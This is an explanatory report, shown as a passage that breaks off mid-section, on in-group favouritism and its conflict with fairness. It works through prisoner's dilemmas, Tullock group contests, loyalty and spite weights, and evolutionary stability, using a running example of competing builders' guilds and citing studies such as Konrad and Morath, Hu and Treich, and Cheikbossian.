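# In-group favouritism as a rule for group competition, and its conflict with fairness

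## What does it mean for favouritism to be rational for a group and unfair to a person?

In-group favouritism is the habit of treating members of one's own group better than outsiders who are otherwise in the same position. The group can be a family, a nation, or a few strangers whom an experimenter has just sorted by their taste in paintings. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel showed in the 1970s that even random assignment to a group can be enough to produce this favouritism. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) reviews experiments that found it among children aged three to seven, in Ugandan communities and in post-war Bosnia. An explicit rule does not reliably stop it. In *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy* (2026), participants who were given a rule for allocating coins broke it, on average, in favour of their own group, and the bias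 was significant in eleven of twelve comparisons.

In-group favouritism looks unfair when we consider how it affects each person. But when groups compete for a prize, a group whose members favour one another can do better than a group of impartial or selfish people. Both judgements can be correct because they concern different people's gains and losses.

### One appointment

Ada belongs to a builders' guild and has a foreman's post to fill. She appoints Ben, a fellow member, over Clara, who belongs to no guild and is better at the job. Suppose the post is worth 10 to whoever holds it, and Clara's better work would have been worth an extra 4 to the people who will live in the houses.

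In economics, a payoff is what a person gets out of an outcome, net of costs. Ada's payoff is the same whichever candidate she picks, so if she cares only about herself, she has no reason to prefer Ben unless the favour somehow benefits her in return. Clara loses 10 for a reason unrelated to foremanship, since she would have the post if she and Ben had swapped guild cards. That is her complaint, and a later section discusses the fairness norms that might support it.

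The guild gains 10 from the appointment. If every member appoints as Ada does, each gets priority for every post that any member controls. This rule could benefit Ada a good deal over her working life, even though she gained nothing by following it this time.

Ben gains the 10 that Clara would have had, and the householders lose 4, so on these numbers favouritism lowers the total benefit by 4. If the other guilds in town adopt the same rule, Ada's guild also loses its chance at the posts they control, and more of the houses are a little worse.

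The total could be different if the rule also created something, such as more willingness to help. Feng Fu, a researcher at Harvard, argued for roughly this. *The positives of playing favorites* (Harvard Gazette, 2012) reports that Fu's study found in-group favouritism critical to establishing a high level of cooperation, to the eventual benefit of the whole. One appointment cannot settle whether Fu is right, but it shows that the answer depends on whether favouritism enlarges the total or only redistributes it.

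### Rational in what sense?

In most of economics, an act is rational if it gives the actor the best payoff, given what others do. People who defend loyalty often call a rule rational if the group would be best off when all its members followed it. Evolutionary theorists ask which behaviour is likely to spread because those who follow it outperform the rest. Fu's remark that playing favourites "can be a winning strategy" fits this evolutionary sense best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that the "evolution" need not be genetic and may be cultural, a change in beliefs and norms over time.

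The prisoner's dilemma is the standard way to show how these meanings differ. In this version, two guild members choose at the same time whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 3. Ada's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben helps | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Ada refuses** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben helps, Ada gets 3 by refusing and 2 by helping. If Ben refuses, she gets 0 by refusing and −1 by helping. She is better off refusing either way, and so is he. Both therefore refuse and get 0, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if both helped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the dilemma arises whenever the payoff is highest for being the only one to refuse, followed by mutual help, then mutual refusal, then being the only one to help.

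Mutual refusal is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Each player therefore does best by refusing, even though the pair does best by following a rule of helping.

In a large population where people meet at random and a fraction p always help while the rest refuse, a helper earns 3p − 1 on average and a refuser earns 3p. Refusers are 1 ahead whatever p is, so helping declines as people imitate the more successful, and the population's average payoff, 2p, falls with it. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, in a population where everyone uses it, it earns more than any rare alternative, or earns the same but does better than the alternative when each meets the alternative. Refusing is evolutionarily stable, since a lone helper among refusers gets −1 while they get 0, but helping is not, since a lone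 refuser among helpers gets 3 while they get 2.

If a population is divided into guilds and the members of one guild help only each other, they earn 2 from each meeting inside the guild, while members of a guild that refuses everyone earn 0 from meetings inside their own guild. The loyal guild therefore does better than the selfish one, but a refuser inside the loyal guild does better than its other members. Whether loyalty spreads depends on how much the success of whole guilds matters compared with success within them.

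The spread of a behaviour does not show that it is good, either. Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, modelled two equal groups fighting over a prize, where each group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Because their population is finite, selection depends on how a person does relative to the others. Extra effort by one fighter raises that fighter's expected winnings and lowers the rivals', and both changes improve the fighter's relative standing. But it also raises the winnings of groupmates who made no extra effort, which worsens the fighter's standing. Konrad and Morath therefore call the group's better chance of winning a "mixed blessing". Under such conditions people can get ahead by making others poorer, which no one would recommend from the standpoint of everyone affected.

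In groups of more than two, the dilemma becomes a problem of public goods, which everyone in the group enjoys whether or not they helped provide them. In the usual laboratory version, the experimenter doubles whatever the players put into a common pot and splits it equally among them. With four players, each point contributed returns half a point to every player, so the contributor loses half a point overall and the group gains one. A player free-rides by taking a share of the pot without contributing.

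The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's example from 1739–40. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for a pretext to "lay the whole burden on others". Contests between groups pose the same problem, since members of the winning group share the prize even if they did not contribute.

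Not every free-rider problem is a prisoner's dilemma, though. When there are few contributors and the good is important, contributing can be in a person's own interest. Someone who happily lets millions of other taxpayers fund the police might still find it worth joining a local patrol if there were no police.

### Loyalty and spite as numbers

To compare models, it helps to write a person's attitudes as weights. Konrad and Morath use a form that will serve throughout:

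utility = own payoff + a × (sum of groupmates' payoffs) − s × (sum of outsiders' payoffs)

Utility is what a person acts to maximise, and payoff is what they end up with. Selection works on payoffs. The weight a is loyalty, where 0 is selfish and 1 means counting a groupmate's gain as one's own. The weight s is spite.

With this utility, a loyal Ada in the table above who gives up 1 so that Ben gets 3 changes her utility by 3a − 1, so she helps whenever a is greater than one third. The four-person common pot has the same threshold, because a contributor loses half a point and each of her three groupmates gains half a point, which changes her utility by 1.5a − 0.5. A fairly modest degree of loyalty, well short of valuing others as much as oneself, is therefore enough to make helping the preferred choice. Loyalty doesn't change the payoffs, however, so a loyal Ada who meets a selfish Ben still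 ends up with −1.

Konrad and Morath only consider values of s at or above zero. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same formula in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, but let the weight on outsiders take either sign, and this report does the same. If s is positive, the person will give something up to harm outsiders. If s is zero, outsiders don't count. If s is negative, the person will give something up to help them. Böhm and colleagues call these attitudes outgroup hate, neglect and love.

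A person then favours the group whenever a is greater than −s. Suppose Ada has a = 0.5 and s = −0.3. Ben's 10 adds 5 to her utility and Clara's 10 would add 3, so she appoints Ben even though she wishes Clara well. If her concern for Clara rose to 0.5, group membership would no longer affect the choice, and the quality of the houses would decide it. Now suppose instead that Ada cares nothing for Ben (a = 0) and has s = 0.2. She would give up as much as 2 to keep Clara from getting the post, so ill will alone is enough to make her appoint Ben. An observer who saw only the appointment could not tell this case from the first.

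Earlier studies of how common each attitude is typically compared what people would give up for an insider with what they would give up for an outsider. A thoroughly selfish person looks impartial on that measure, because they give up nothing for either. Böhm and colleagues instead had people divide money between an insider and an outsider with nothing at stake for themselves. Their five studies had 1,121 participants, including German students and supporters of the rival football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04. Of the 2,156 observations, about half fell into classes that the researchers label universalist, 43 percent into classes they label weakly parochial, and about 6 percent into all the remaining classes, including the strongly parochial ones. The exact shares shouldn't be given much weight, because they are pooled from fairly specific samples, but they do suggest that a mild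 preference for insiders is far more common than a wish to see outsiders lose.

We can't tell from people's behaviour in a conflict which weight led to it. The football fans also played a game in which contributing both benefited their own side and cost the other side money. Either a high a or a high s could lead a fan to contribute. Both the measure of altruism and the measure of group preference helped predict who contributed.

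### Liking insiders, or expecting more of them

Ada might also appoint Ben with no feeling for the guild (a = 0 and s = 0), because she expects guild members to return favours. Everett, Faber and Crockett call these two reasons for favouring the guild preferences and beliefs, and the obvious way to tell them apart is to make it impossible for members to return favours.

In 1993, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues repeated Tajfel's experiment, in which people allocate money between members of arbitrary groups, and added a condition in which the allocators received a fixed payment that no one else's decision could change. Favouritism appeared in the original set-up but not in the new one. A 2014 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet and colleagues suggests that expected returns explain only part of the effect. Favouritism measured 0.42 standard deviations in games where the players' outcomes depended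 on one another and 0.19 in games where they did not. Everett, Faber and Crockett conclude that both expected returns and attachment to the group produce favouritism, but note that much of the evidence for expected returns comes from artificial groups, to which people have little reason to feel attached.

Expecting kindness from insiders gives a selfish person a reason to be kind only if that kindness depends on her own conduct, because she will meet the same insider again or because word gets round the guild. Otherwise, as the table shows, if Ada is selfish and certain that Ben will help, her best reply is to refuse and collect 3. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) reports that studies consistently find people expecting more cooperation from insiders, but that results are mixed on whether people help insiders to protect a reputation among them.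 The mixed results are awkward for a purely self-interested account, but less so if many people simply like to return kindness, which is itself a preference.

Expectations can also lead people to treat insiders and outsiders differently, even when no favours are involved and they have no preference for their own group. Weber (2026), in *Coarse Agents and Intergroup Phenomena*, imagines an engineer deciding how carefully to prepare for a design review, where preparation is more worthwhile if the other reviewer prepares too. She knows the habits of each colleague in her own department but only the average preparation time in another department, so she judges anyone from there by that average.

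The difference need not favour insiders, either. In Weber's model of large and evenly matched departments, workers who find effort easy bring out more effort in each other when paired within a department, while those who find it hard work harder when paired across departments, because the average worker in the other department is better than the colleague they would have had in their own.

It matters in practice which route is operating. An employer who published individual preparation records would remove the distinction Weber describes, but would not change Ada's favouritism if it came from fondness for her guild.

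### Judging a rule by its run of cases

Ada probably didn't calculate anything. "Appoint a member if one is available" is a heuristic, a simple rule she follows by default. In *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, the game theorist Robert Aumann calls a person act-rational if they pick the best act in each situation, and rule-rational if they follow the rule that does best on the whole for situations of that kind.

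His main illustration is the ultimatum game. One player proposes a split of $100 and the other accepts or rejects it, with rejection leaving both with nothing. The players are strangers who will never deal with each other again. Responders usually reject an 80–20 split, which loses them $20 when judged as a single act. But a rule of refusing to be exploited presumably serves people well in ordinary life, and pride makes them follow it. The laboratory is an unusual case in which the rule works badly, and a single outcome, good or bad, doesn't show whether a rule is a good one.

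The same reasoning can favour loyalty. Suppose Ada has the chance to help 100 fellow members, giving up 1 unit each time, and 80 of them will each return 3 units if she does. If she helps them all, she gains 160 from the reliable ones and loses 20 on the others, a net gain of 140. Helping only the reliable ones would earn her 160, but if she must give up more than 0.2 units to check each of the 100 members, she does better by helping them all.

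This defence can fail in two ways. First, it may average over the wrong cases. A rule that works for choosing foremen may be disastrous for choosing scaffolding inspectors, and averaging over both jobs hides this. Second, the average benefit to guild members may not extend to outsiders. Ada recovers on one day what she loses on another because she belongs to the guild. Clara is outside it and doesn't recover her losses. If guild members control most of the posts in town, the same rule puts her at a disadvantage every time she applies.

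## Why does a contest between groups reward loyalty?

In the common-pot game, a selfish group ends up poorer than a loyal one, but nobody takes anything from it. When two groups want the same prize, the selfish group also loses that prize to the loyal one. Suppose Ada's guild and a second guild in the town each have four members, and the council will grant one guild a charter worth 100 to each member of that guild. The guilds compete by petitioning the council. Each member decides how much time and money to spend on the petition, and nobody gets any of it back.

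Economists call this a group contest. *Reward and punishment in a team contest* gives the example of architects' offices competing to design an opera house, where every office member's work is costly and the losing teams' work comes to nothing. To model such cases, economists usually borrow a formula from Gordon Tullock, who studied rent-seeking, the spending of resources to win an advantage instead of producing something. His contest success function turns the efforts of the rival sides into chances of winning. In its simplest form, a group's chance is its share of the total effort. If A is the total effort of Ada's guild and B is the total effort of the other, then

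chance that Ada's guild wins = A ÷ (A + B)

If Ada's guild spends 30 and its rival spends 10, Ada's guild has a 75 percent chance of winning. Only the ratio matters (*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, 2025), so spending 3 against 1 gives the same chance. If neither guild spends anything, each has an even chance.

A member's payoff is the guild's chance of winning times Q, the value of the prize to each member, minus whatever that member spent.

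### What a selfish member pays

When Ada spends a little more, her guild's chance rises at a rate of B ÷ (A + B)² for each unit. If she is selfish, she gains Q times that and pays 1, so she stops when

Q × B ÷ (A + B)² = 1

A selfish member of the other guild stops spending when the same condition holds with A in the numerator instead of B. Both conditions hold only if A = B, which gives Q ÷ 4A = 1. Each guild therefore spends Q/4 in total, or Q/(4n) per member if its n members share the cost equally. With four members and a prize of 100, each guild spends 25 and each member spends 6.25. The guilds have even chances, so each member's expected payoff is 50 − 6.25 = 43.75.

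At this point, one more unit from Ada would raise her guild's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That is worth 1 to her, the same as the unit she gives up. But it is also worth 1 to each of her three guildmates, so the guild would gain 4 in total. Ada stops here because she counts only her own quarter of the gain. Members can therefore free-ride even when everyone contributes something, because their contributions add up to much less than would be best for the guild.

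For the eight people together, though, Ada's extra unit would be wasted, because her guild would gain 4 and the other guild would lose 4. All eight would be better off if nobody petitioned, since each would get 50. But that isn't an equilibrium, because any one of them could win the charter for their guild with a token effort.

The model assumes that members share costs equally. The condition above fixes only the guild's total spending, and if Ada paid the whole 25 while the others paid nothing, none of them could gain by changing what they paid. The model therefore explains how much a selfish group spends in total better than it explains how much each member spends.

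### Loyalty makes the prize look larger

Hu and Treich (2018), in *Intergroup conflict with intragroup altruism*, added loyalty to this contest. A member with loyalty a counts her own Q and also a share a of the Q that each groupmate would receive. She therefore acts as though the prize were worth

perceived prize = [1 + a(n − 1)] × Q

The perceived prize is 100 for a selfish guild member and 400 for a fully loyal one (a = 1). In equilibrium, a group's chance of winning is its perceived prize divided by the sum of both groups' perceived prizes. Its total effort is the product of its perceived prize, its chance of winning and its chance of losing.

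If Ada's guild is fully loyal and the other is selfish, Ada's guild has a 400 ÷ 500, or 80 percent, chance of winning. It spends 400 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 64 in total, or 16 per member, so each member expects 80 − 16 = 64. The selfish guild has a 20 percent chance and spends 16, or 4 per member, so each member expects 20 − 4 = 16. If both guilds are loyal, the chances are even again, but each guild spends 100, or 25 per member, so everyone expects 50 − 25 = 25.

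The table gives the expected payoff per member, with Ada's guild first.

| | Other guild selfish | Other guild loyal |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada's guild selfish** | 43.75, 43.75 | 16, 64 |
| **Ada's guild loyal** | 64, 16 | 25, 25 |

Loyalty raises each member's payoff from 43.75 to 64 against a selfish rival, and from 16 to 25 against a loyal one. It is therefore the dominant policy for each guild, meaning it is better whatever the other guild does. But when both guilds are loyal, all eight people get 25 instead of the 43.75 they would get if both were selfish. This is a prisoner's dilemma between groups. Loyalty is the cooperative choice within a guild, but between guilds it is the equivalent of refusing to help.

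A guild can benefit from partial loyalty. With a = 1/3 against a selfish rival, its perceived prize is 200, its chance of winning is two in three, and its members expect about 55.6. That gives them more than half of the possible gain from loyalty. Their payoff keeps rising with loyalty up to a = 1, whatever the rival's level of loyalty.

A guild's loyalty also changes how much its rival spends. A selfish guild spends 25 against another selfish guild but only 16 against a loyal one, because extra effort has less effect on its chances. Rusch (2023), in *The Logic of Human Intergroup Conflict*, calls this the discouragement effect and lists it among the few results that hold across most models of conflict. A loyal guild instead spends more against a loyal rival, 100 rather than 64. Hu and Treich show that the two groups' total effort always rises with loyalty, even when one side cuts back. In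 the example, the total is 50 with no loyal guilds, 80 with one and 200 with two.

### Spite and impartial concern in the same contest

Loyalty pays here because it makes people fight harder, and ill will towards the rival does that as well. When everyone has the same loyalty a and spite s, Konrad and Morath find that each member spends

(Q ÷ 4n) × [1 + a(n − 1) + sn]

This gives 25 when a = 1 and s = 0, as before, and also when a = 0 and s = 0.75. A guild whose members don't care about one another but dislike their rivals that much would fight as hard as a fully loyal guild and win as often.

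The formula also works when s is negative. Suppose the members of both guilds give everyone else, insider or outsider, the same positive weight w, so that a = w and s = −w. The bracket then becomes 1 − w. At w = 0.5 everyone spends half as much as a selfish person would and expects about 46.9. At w = 1 nobody spends anything, because a fully impartial person sees that four people will get the charter whichever guild wins.

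But a group of such people does badly against a selfish one. If the members of Ada's guild have w = 0.5 and their rivals are selfish, the guild has a one-in-three chance of winning, and its members expect 30.6 while the rivals expect 61.1. A fully impartial guild would let its rival win the charter with almost no effort. So in this contest, impartial concern is best for everyone if both groups have it, but bad for a group that has it alone.

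### The free-rider inside the loyal group

Suppose that Ada's guild is the only loyal one, but Ben is selfish and spends nothing. The other three still spend 16 each, so the guild's total falls from 64 to 48 and its chance falls to 48 ÷ 64, or 75 percent. Ben gets 75 instead of the 64 he would have got by spending 16 too. Ada and the other two each fall to 75 − 16 = 59. Ben has no reason to add even a little, since his first unit would return only about 0.39 to him.

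Ben gains 11 by paying nothing, but each of his three guildmates loses 5, so the guild is 4 worse off. Each member of the other guild goes from 16 to 21. Ben does best by paying nothing, his guild does best if all four members pay, and the eight people together do best if nobody pays. Ben's free-riding raises the total payoff of the eight from 320 to 336, so a person can be disloyal to the guild and unintentionally benefit the town.

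In *Collective Rent Dissipation*, Nitzan (1991) studied this advantage of free-riding in contests among any number of groups. Rent dissipation is the part of a prize's value that competitors use up in fighting for it. The charter is worth 400 in total to the four people who win it. Two selfish guilds use up 50, an eighth of its value, while two loyal guilds use up 200, or half. Two individuals fighting over a prize of 400 would also use up half. Full loyalty makes a group fight as though it were one person, which is good for the group only if its rival doesn't do the same.

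The figure of 75 applies when the others' efforts stay fixed. If Ada and the other two loyal members can see that Ben is selfish, they will make up for what he doesn't spend. They still care about the whole guild's gain, including Ben's, so they each spend 21.3 to bring the guild's total back to 64. Ben then gets 80 and they get 58.7 each. The more clearly loyal members see that someone isn't contributing, the more they spend, which leaves them worse off.

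Free-riding is also profitable when both guilds are loyal. Ben would get about 43 by paying nothing, compared with 25 if he did his part. The contest alone doesn't determine how much loyalty can persist despite this incentive.

### Larger groups and divided prizes

So far the guilds have been equal in size. *Rent-seeking for pure public goods* (Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg, 1990) is the classic treatment of unequal groups, where every member of the winning group enjoys the prize in full. Hu and Treich credit it with the result that if people are selfish, a group's size doesn't affect how much it spends. A guild of eight and a guild of four would each spend 25 on the charter and have an even chance of winning, though each member of the larger guild would pay less.

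Loyalty changes this, because each member of the larger guild now counts the gains of more groupmates. If both guilds are fully loyal, the guild of eight acts as though the charter were worth 800 and the guild of four as though it were worth 400, so the larger guild wins two times in three. Members of both guilds spend about 22.2 each. After that spending, each member's expected gain is 44.4 in the larger guild and 11.1 in the smaller. With a prize of this kind, having more members helps a group win only if they care about one another.

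Many prizes have to be divided. Suppose the council offers a building contract worth 400 in place of the charter, and the winning guild splits it equally. Each member of a guild of four still gets 100, but each member of a guild of eight gets only 50. If everyone is selfish, the smaller guild now acts as though the prize were worth 100 and the larger as though it were worth 50, so the smaller guild wins two times in three. This is the group size paradox, which the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. Partial loyalty reduces the smaller guild's advantage, and full loyalty removes it, because a member who counts everyone's share counts the whole 400 however many people divide it.

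Most real prizes are mixed. A town that wins a piece of land may divide the fields and share the safety of a better border. Hu and Treich let a fraction λ of the prize be enjoyed by all and the rest be divided, and they work out how much loyalty a group of size n needs before growth makes it fight harder. Written out, the condition is

a ≥ (1 − λ) ÷ [(1 − λ) + λn²]

A group of four needs a loyalty of 1/17 (about 0.06) if half of the prize is shared in full, and 0.36 if a tenth is shared in full. The loyalty needed falls quickly as the group grows, so the paradox looks fairly fragile once people have some concern for their groupmates.

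That conclusion depends on people caring as much for each member of a large group as for each member of a small one, which seems doubtful. If a member's loyalty to each groupmate were inversely proportional to the number of groupmates, a(n − 1) would stay the same as the group grew, and so would the perceived value of a fully shared prize. A bigger group would then have no advantage even with such a prize. Hu and Treich mention loyalty that varies with group size as a possible extension, and it may matter more than anything else in this part of the model.

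A group can also get effort out of selfish members by changing how it divides the prize. Nitzan considered rules that split part of the prize equally and the rest in proportion to what each member contributed. If both guilds divided the whole contract by contribution, the free-rider problem would disappear, as Cheikbossian (2021) notes in *Evolutionarily stable in-group altruism in intergroup conflict over (local) public goods*, because the contest would become one between individuals. But members would be much worse off than under mutual loyalty, because they would be fighting their own guildmates as well as their rivals. Eight people each fighting for their own share of 400 would spend 43.75 apiece and expect a net gain of 6.25, compared with 25 under mutual loyalty.

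Larger groups may do better when groups can choose their own rule for sharing the prize. In *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, where each group's members choose their efforts without seeing the other groups' rules, the larger group always has the better chance of winning unless the prize is purely private. The group with the lower chance of winning picks the rule with stronger incentives.

### When one member's work depends on another's

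The contest so far adds up everyone's effort, so Ada's work can replace Ben's. This suits a group raising money for a petition, but it suits an architects' office less well, since a bid for an opera house with excellent drawings and no cost estimate will probably lose.

In the extreme case, only the lowest contribution on each side counts. Suppose the members of Ada's loyal guild each spend 16 and their rivals each spend 4. The guild still has an 80 percent chance of winning, since 16 ÷ 20 is 0.8. If Ben now spends nothing, the guild has no chance and he gets 0. If he spends 8, the chance falls to two in three and he gets 58.7. His best choice is to spend the full 16 and get 64, even though he is selfish, as long as he trusts the other members to do the same.

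Cheikbossian studied situations between these cases, using groups of two. He found that when all members are equally loyal, the degree to which their efforts complement each other does not affect how hard they fight, but it does affect how a partner responds to one person's loyalty. With two groups, if one partner becomes a little more loyal and works harder, the other works less when their efforts can easily replace each other and harder when they strongly complement each other. A person therefore gains more from being loyal in a team whose members need each other's work.

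At the opposite extreme, a group performs as well as its best member. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025) uses this rule and assumes that members know how much they themselves value winning, but not how much other people do. Two members may then do the same work, or each may leave it to the other, and the paper finds that sharing information within the group helps them coordinate. With full information, one person should do all the work. If the loyal guild sent a single champion to plead before the council, he would spend 64 and be left with 16, while each of his guildmates got 80. Full loyalty would make him willing to do this, but it is hard to call the arrangement good for him.

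### What the numbers depend on

The strongest assumption is that members value the prize equally. Suppose everyone is selfish and Ada values the charter at 120, while her three guildmates value it at 100. Ada will then pay for the whole petition, because by the time she stops, another unit of spending is worth less than 1 to each of the others. Baik and Lee (2025) get the same result in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, where members can also work against their own side, as they might if some of them would rather lose. In their equilibrium without sabotage, only the person who values the prize most makes any effort. Full loyalty would remove the problem, since every member would then count the same total gain to the group. Rusch describes two other solutions, in which those with the most at stake punish the idle or promise them a larger share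 of the spoils.

The payoffs also depend on each guild knowing how loyal the other is. If the selfish guild didn't realise that Ada's had become loyal and went on spending 25, the loyal guild would spend 75 and its members would each expect 56.25. That is less than the 64 they would expect if the rival knew and spent less, but still more than the 43.75 they would expect if both guilds were selfish.

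A more general version of Tullock's formula raises each side's effort to a power before working out the shares. A power below 1 makes extra effort count for less. At a power of one half, the loyal guild's chance against a selfish rival falls from 80 percent to 67 percent. The four payoffs become 55.6 for the only loyal guild, 46.9 when both are selfish, 37.5 when both are loyal and 30.6 for the only selfish guild. They rank in the same order as before, so the dilemma remains, but it is milder.

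Loyalty brings a larger advantage when there are more rival groups. With three guilds of four, all selfish, each member has an expected payoff of 27.8. If one guild becomes fully loyal, its chance of winning rises from a third to 78 percent and its members' expected payoff rises to 60.5, while members of the other two guilds can expect 8.6.

The models also assume that people are selfish unless the modeller gives them some loyalty. Cheikbossian notes that subjects in laboratory contests generally put in more than this assumption predicts, so the baseline of 43.75 is better read as a reference point than as a forecast.

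Perhaps the most important assumption is that the guilds have to fight for the charter. They could instead draw lots for it and save the cost of petitioning. Loyalty would still help a guild, because it would improve the guild's agreed odds in the draw. If a loyal guild and a selfish one fight, they expect 64 and 16 per member, so an agreement that split the saving equally would give them chances of 74 and 26 percent. Two loyal guilds would agree on even chances, and every member would expect 50, so the mutual loyalty that costs everyone so much in the table would cost them nothing.

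Rusch reviews three explanations of why groups fail to reach such agreements. They may misjudge what they would lose or gain by fighting, they may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain, or the prize may be impossible to divide, as when two faiths each want to be the only state religion. A lottery can decide who gets an indivisible prize, but only if the loser accepts the draw. Members of a loyal guild that has just lost a lottery still care as much about the charter as before, and one more petition would give them a good chance of getting it.

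## How much loyalty survives when members can free-ride?

A loyal guild wins the charter more often than a selfish one, but a selfish member of the loyal guild ends up richer than his guildmates. If people imitate whoever does well, or if richer people raise more children who take after them, a loyal guild should gradually fill up with free-riders. How far this goes depends on the other effects of a person's loyalty.

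Economists often study such questions with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In this approach, people first act on their preferences, so a loyal Ada spends whatever maximises her utility, including the part that comes from her guildmates' gains. Preferences then spread or die out according to the payoffs people end up with. If Ada is left with less than other people, fewer people will later share her loyalty.

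### Getting ahead of seven other people

Konrad and Morath apply this approach to the contest between two guilds. In their model, the 2n contestants are the whole population, and a newcomer with unusual preferences succeeds if their payoff is higher than the average payoff of everyone else.

Suppose all eight members of the two guilds spend the same amount, and then Ada spends slightly more, raising her guild's chance of winning by one percentage point. With a prize of 100, she gains 1 before counting the cost. Each of her three guildmates also gains 1 without paying anything extra, which is the "mixed blessing" from earlier. Each of the four rivals loses 1. The other seven people lose 1 in total, or 1/7 each on average, so Ada's lead over their average grows by 1 + 1/7.

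To stay ahead of the others, then, a person should spend 8/7 of what a selfish person would. That is 7.14 instead of 6.25. For guilds of any size, the stable effort per person is

Q ÷ [2(2n − 1)]

compared with the selfish Q ÷ 4n. The difference exists only because Ada has one more rival than she has guildmates, since she is not her own guildmate.

The difference is small, and so is the penalty for ignoring it. If everyone else spends 7.14 and a selfish Ben spends 6.25, he gets 42.96, slightly more than the 42.86 he would have got by spending 7.14 too. But his saving lowers each guildmate's payoff by about 0.8 and raises each rival's by about 0.8. Because there are more rivals than guildmates, the others now average 42.97, about 0.014 more than Ben. In a population of eight, ordinary luck would probably matter far more than that.

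### Loyalty and spite as substitutes

Many different preferences lead people to spend the stable amount. Konrad and Morath show that, when everyone has the same loyalty a and spite s, the stable combinations are those with

a = 1 ÷ [(2n − 1)(n − 1)] − s × n ÷ (n − 1)

where neither weight is below zero. For guilds of four, this is the same as 3a + 4s = 1/7. The 3 and the 4 are the numbers of guildmates and rivals whose payoffs Ada's effort affects. If she has no spite, her stable loyalty is 1/21, or about 0.048. If she has no loyalty, her stable spite is 1/28, or about 0.036.

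Loyalty and spite can replace each other because Ada decides only how much to spend, and both attitudes make her spend more. If she became more loyal without becoming less spiteful, she would spend more than 7.14 and fall behind. A fall of 0.03 in her spite would cancel out a rise of 0.04 in her loyalty.

Selection in this model therefore determines how hard people fight, but not whether they do it out of love for their guild or ill will towards outsiders. Konrad and Morath's theorem covers only people who are neutral or hostile to outsiders, but the same arithmetic works for people who wish them well. For example, someone with a = 0.18 and s = −0.1 also spends 7.14. So 0.048 limits loyalty only for people who have no goodwill towards outsiders. In all of these combinations people favour the guild, because a is always greater than −s. Equal concern for everyone can't be stable here, because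 people would then spend less than a selfish person does.

A loyalty of 0.048 is so weak that Ada would give up 1 for a guildmate only if he gained more than 21. Smaller groups sustain more loyalty. In a group of two, stable loyalty without spite is one third, and each person spends 16.7, compared with 12.5 if both were selfish. That loyalty falls to 0.1 in a group of three and to about 0.0002 in a group of fifty. Konrad and Morath suggest that this decline with size could be tested.

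Full loyalty, about twenty times the stable level, would serve the guild best. If each guild knew how loyal the other was, a fully loyal guild would beat one at the stable level 78 percent of the time, and its members would each expect a payoff of 60.5, compared with 42.9 if both guilds were at the stable level.

But the guild can't become fully loyal one member at a time. If Ada alone becomes fully loyal, she spends 25, as she would if everyone were like her. She gets 36.9, while the other seven average 41.2 and her guildmates do best of all. Full loyalty also wouldn't last if everyone had it, because a member who then spent nothing would end up well ahead of the others.

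### Does the result depend on what people believe?

The oddest assumption in the model is that each person believes that everyone else shares their preferences. Konrad and Morath call these "robust beliefs". The belief is true in a population where everyone is alike, but a newcomer with different preferences would be mistaken. For example, a lone loyalist would still think she was surrounded by loyalists.

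Konrad and Morath defend the assumption by showing that the same combinations of loyalty and spite remain stable if the newcomer instead knows exactly what the others are like. They remain stable because people with these preferences respond best to seven others who each spend 7.14 by spending 7.14 too, while a person with any other preferences would choose a different amount. Accurate beliefs would make the fully loyal Ada worse off, because she would see how little her guildmates spent, spend 57 herself and be left with 16.

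The size of the population matters much more. Suppose the eight contestants live in a town of 800, where a hundred such contests take place, and Ada's preferences spread if she does better than the average of the other 799 residents. Hurting four rivals now barely lowers that average. By the same reasoning as before, stable spending falls back almost to 6.25, and stable loyalty without spite falls to about 0.0004. So Konrad and Morath's result applies mainly to small, closed populations in which people's success is measured against those they compete with.

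*Evolution of preferences in structured populations* (Alger, Weibull and Lehmann, 2020) summarises earlier work showing that selfishness can resist other preferences if the population is very large and uniform, people meet at random, and nobody knows anyone else's preferences but everyone's beliefs are right on average. To find substantial loyalty in a large population, we need to drop one of these conditions.

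### When people can see who is loyal

In Konrad and Morath's model, nobody else changes their behaviour when Ada becomes more loyal. If others can observe her loyalty, they may respond to it, which changes her payoff.

Eaton, Eswaran and Oxoby (2011), in *Us and 'Them'*, argue that a sense of identity evolved because it helped people survive. In their model, two teams of two compete for a shared resource, and the members then work on what their team has taken. Cheikbossian reports that simulations of the model produced both loyalty to the teammate and spite towards the other team. Konrad and Morath point out that having two activities, fighting and producing, allows each attitude to develop in a separate activity. But the simulations cover only one fairly specific model, so they don't show how general the result is.

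Cheikbossian's model gives an exact level of surviving loyalty for contests among any number of pairs in a very large population. That level depends mostly on how Ben responds when Ada becomes more loyal and works harder.

Suppose Ada and Ben are partners in one of two competing pairs. If Ada has loyalty a, she adds effort until one more unit brings her back only 1 ÷ (1 + a), because the rest of her motive is Ben's gain. If Ben responds to that unit by adding b units, the two together bring her (1 + b) ÷ (1 + a). This equals the unit she added exactly when a = b. Stable loyalty therefore equals the change in a partner's effort for each unit added to one's own. If Ben adds half a unit, stable loyalty is one half. If he cuts back by a third of a unit, it is minus one third, meaning that Ada would accept some loss to make Ben worse off.

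As before, Ben adds effort if the partners need each other's work and cuts back if his can replace hers. Economists measure how easily one person's effort can replace another's with the elasticity of substitution. Cheikbossian's formula gives these levels of stable loyalty:

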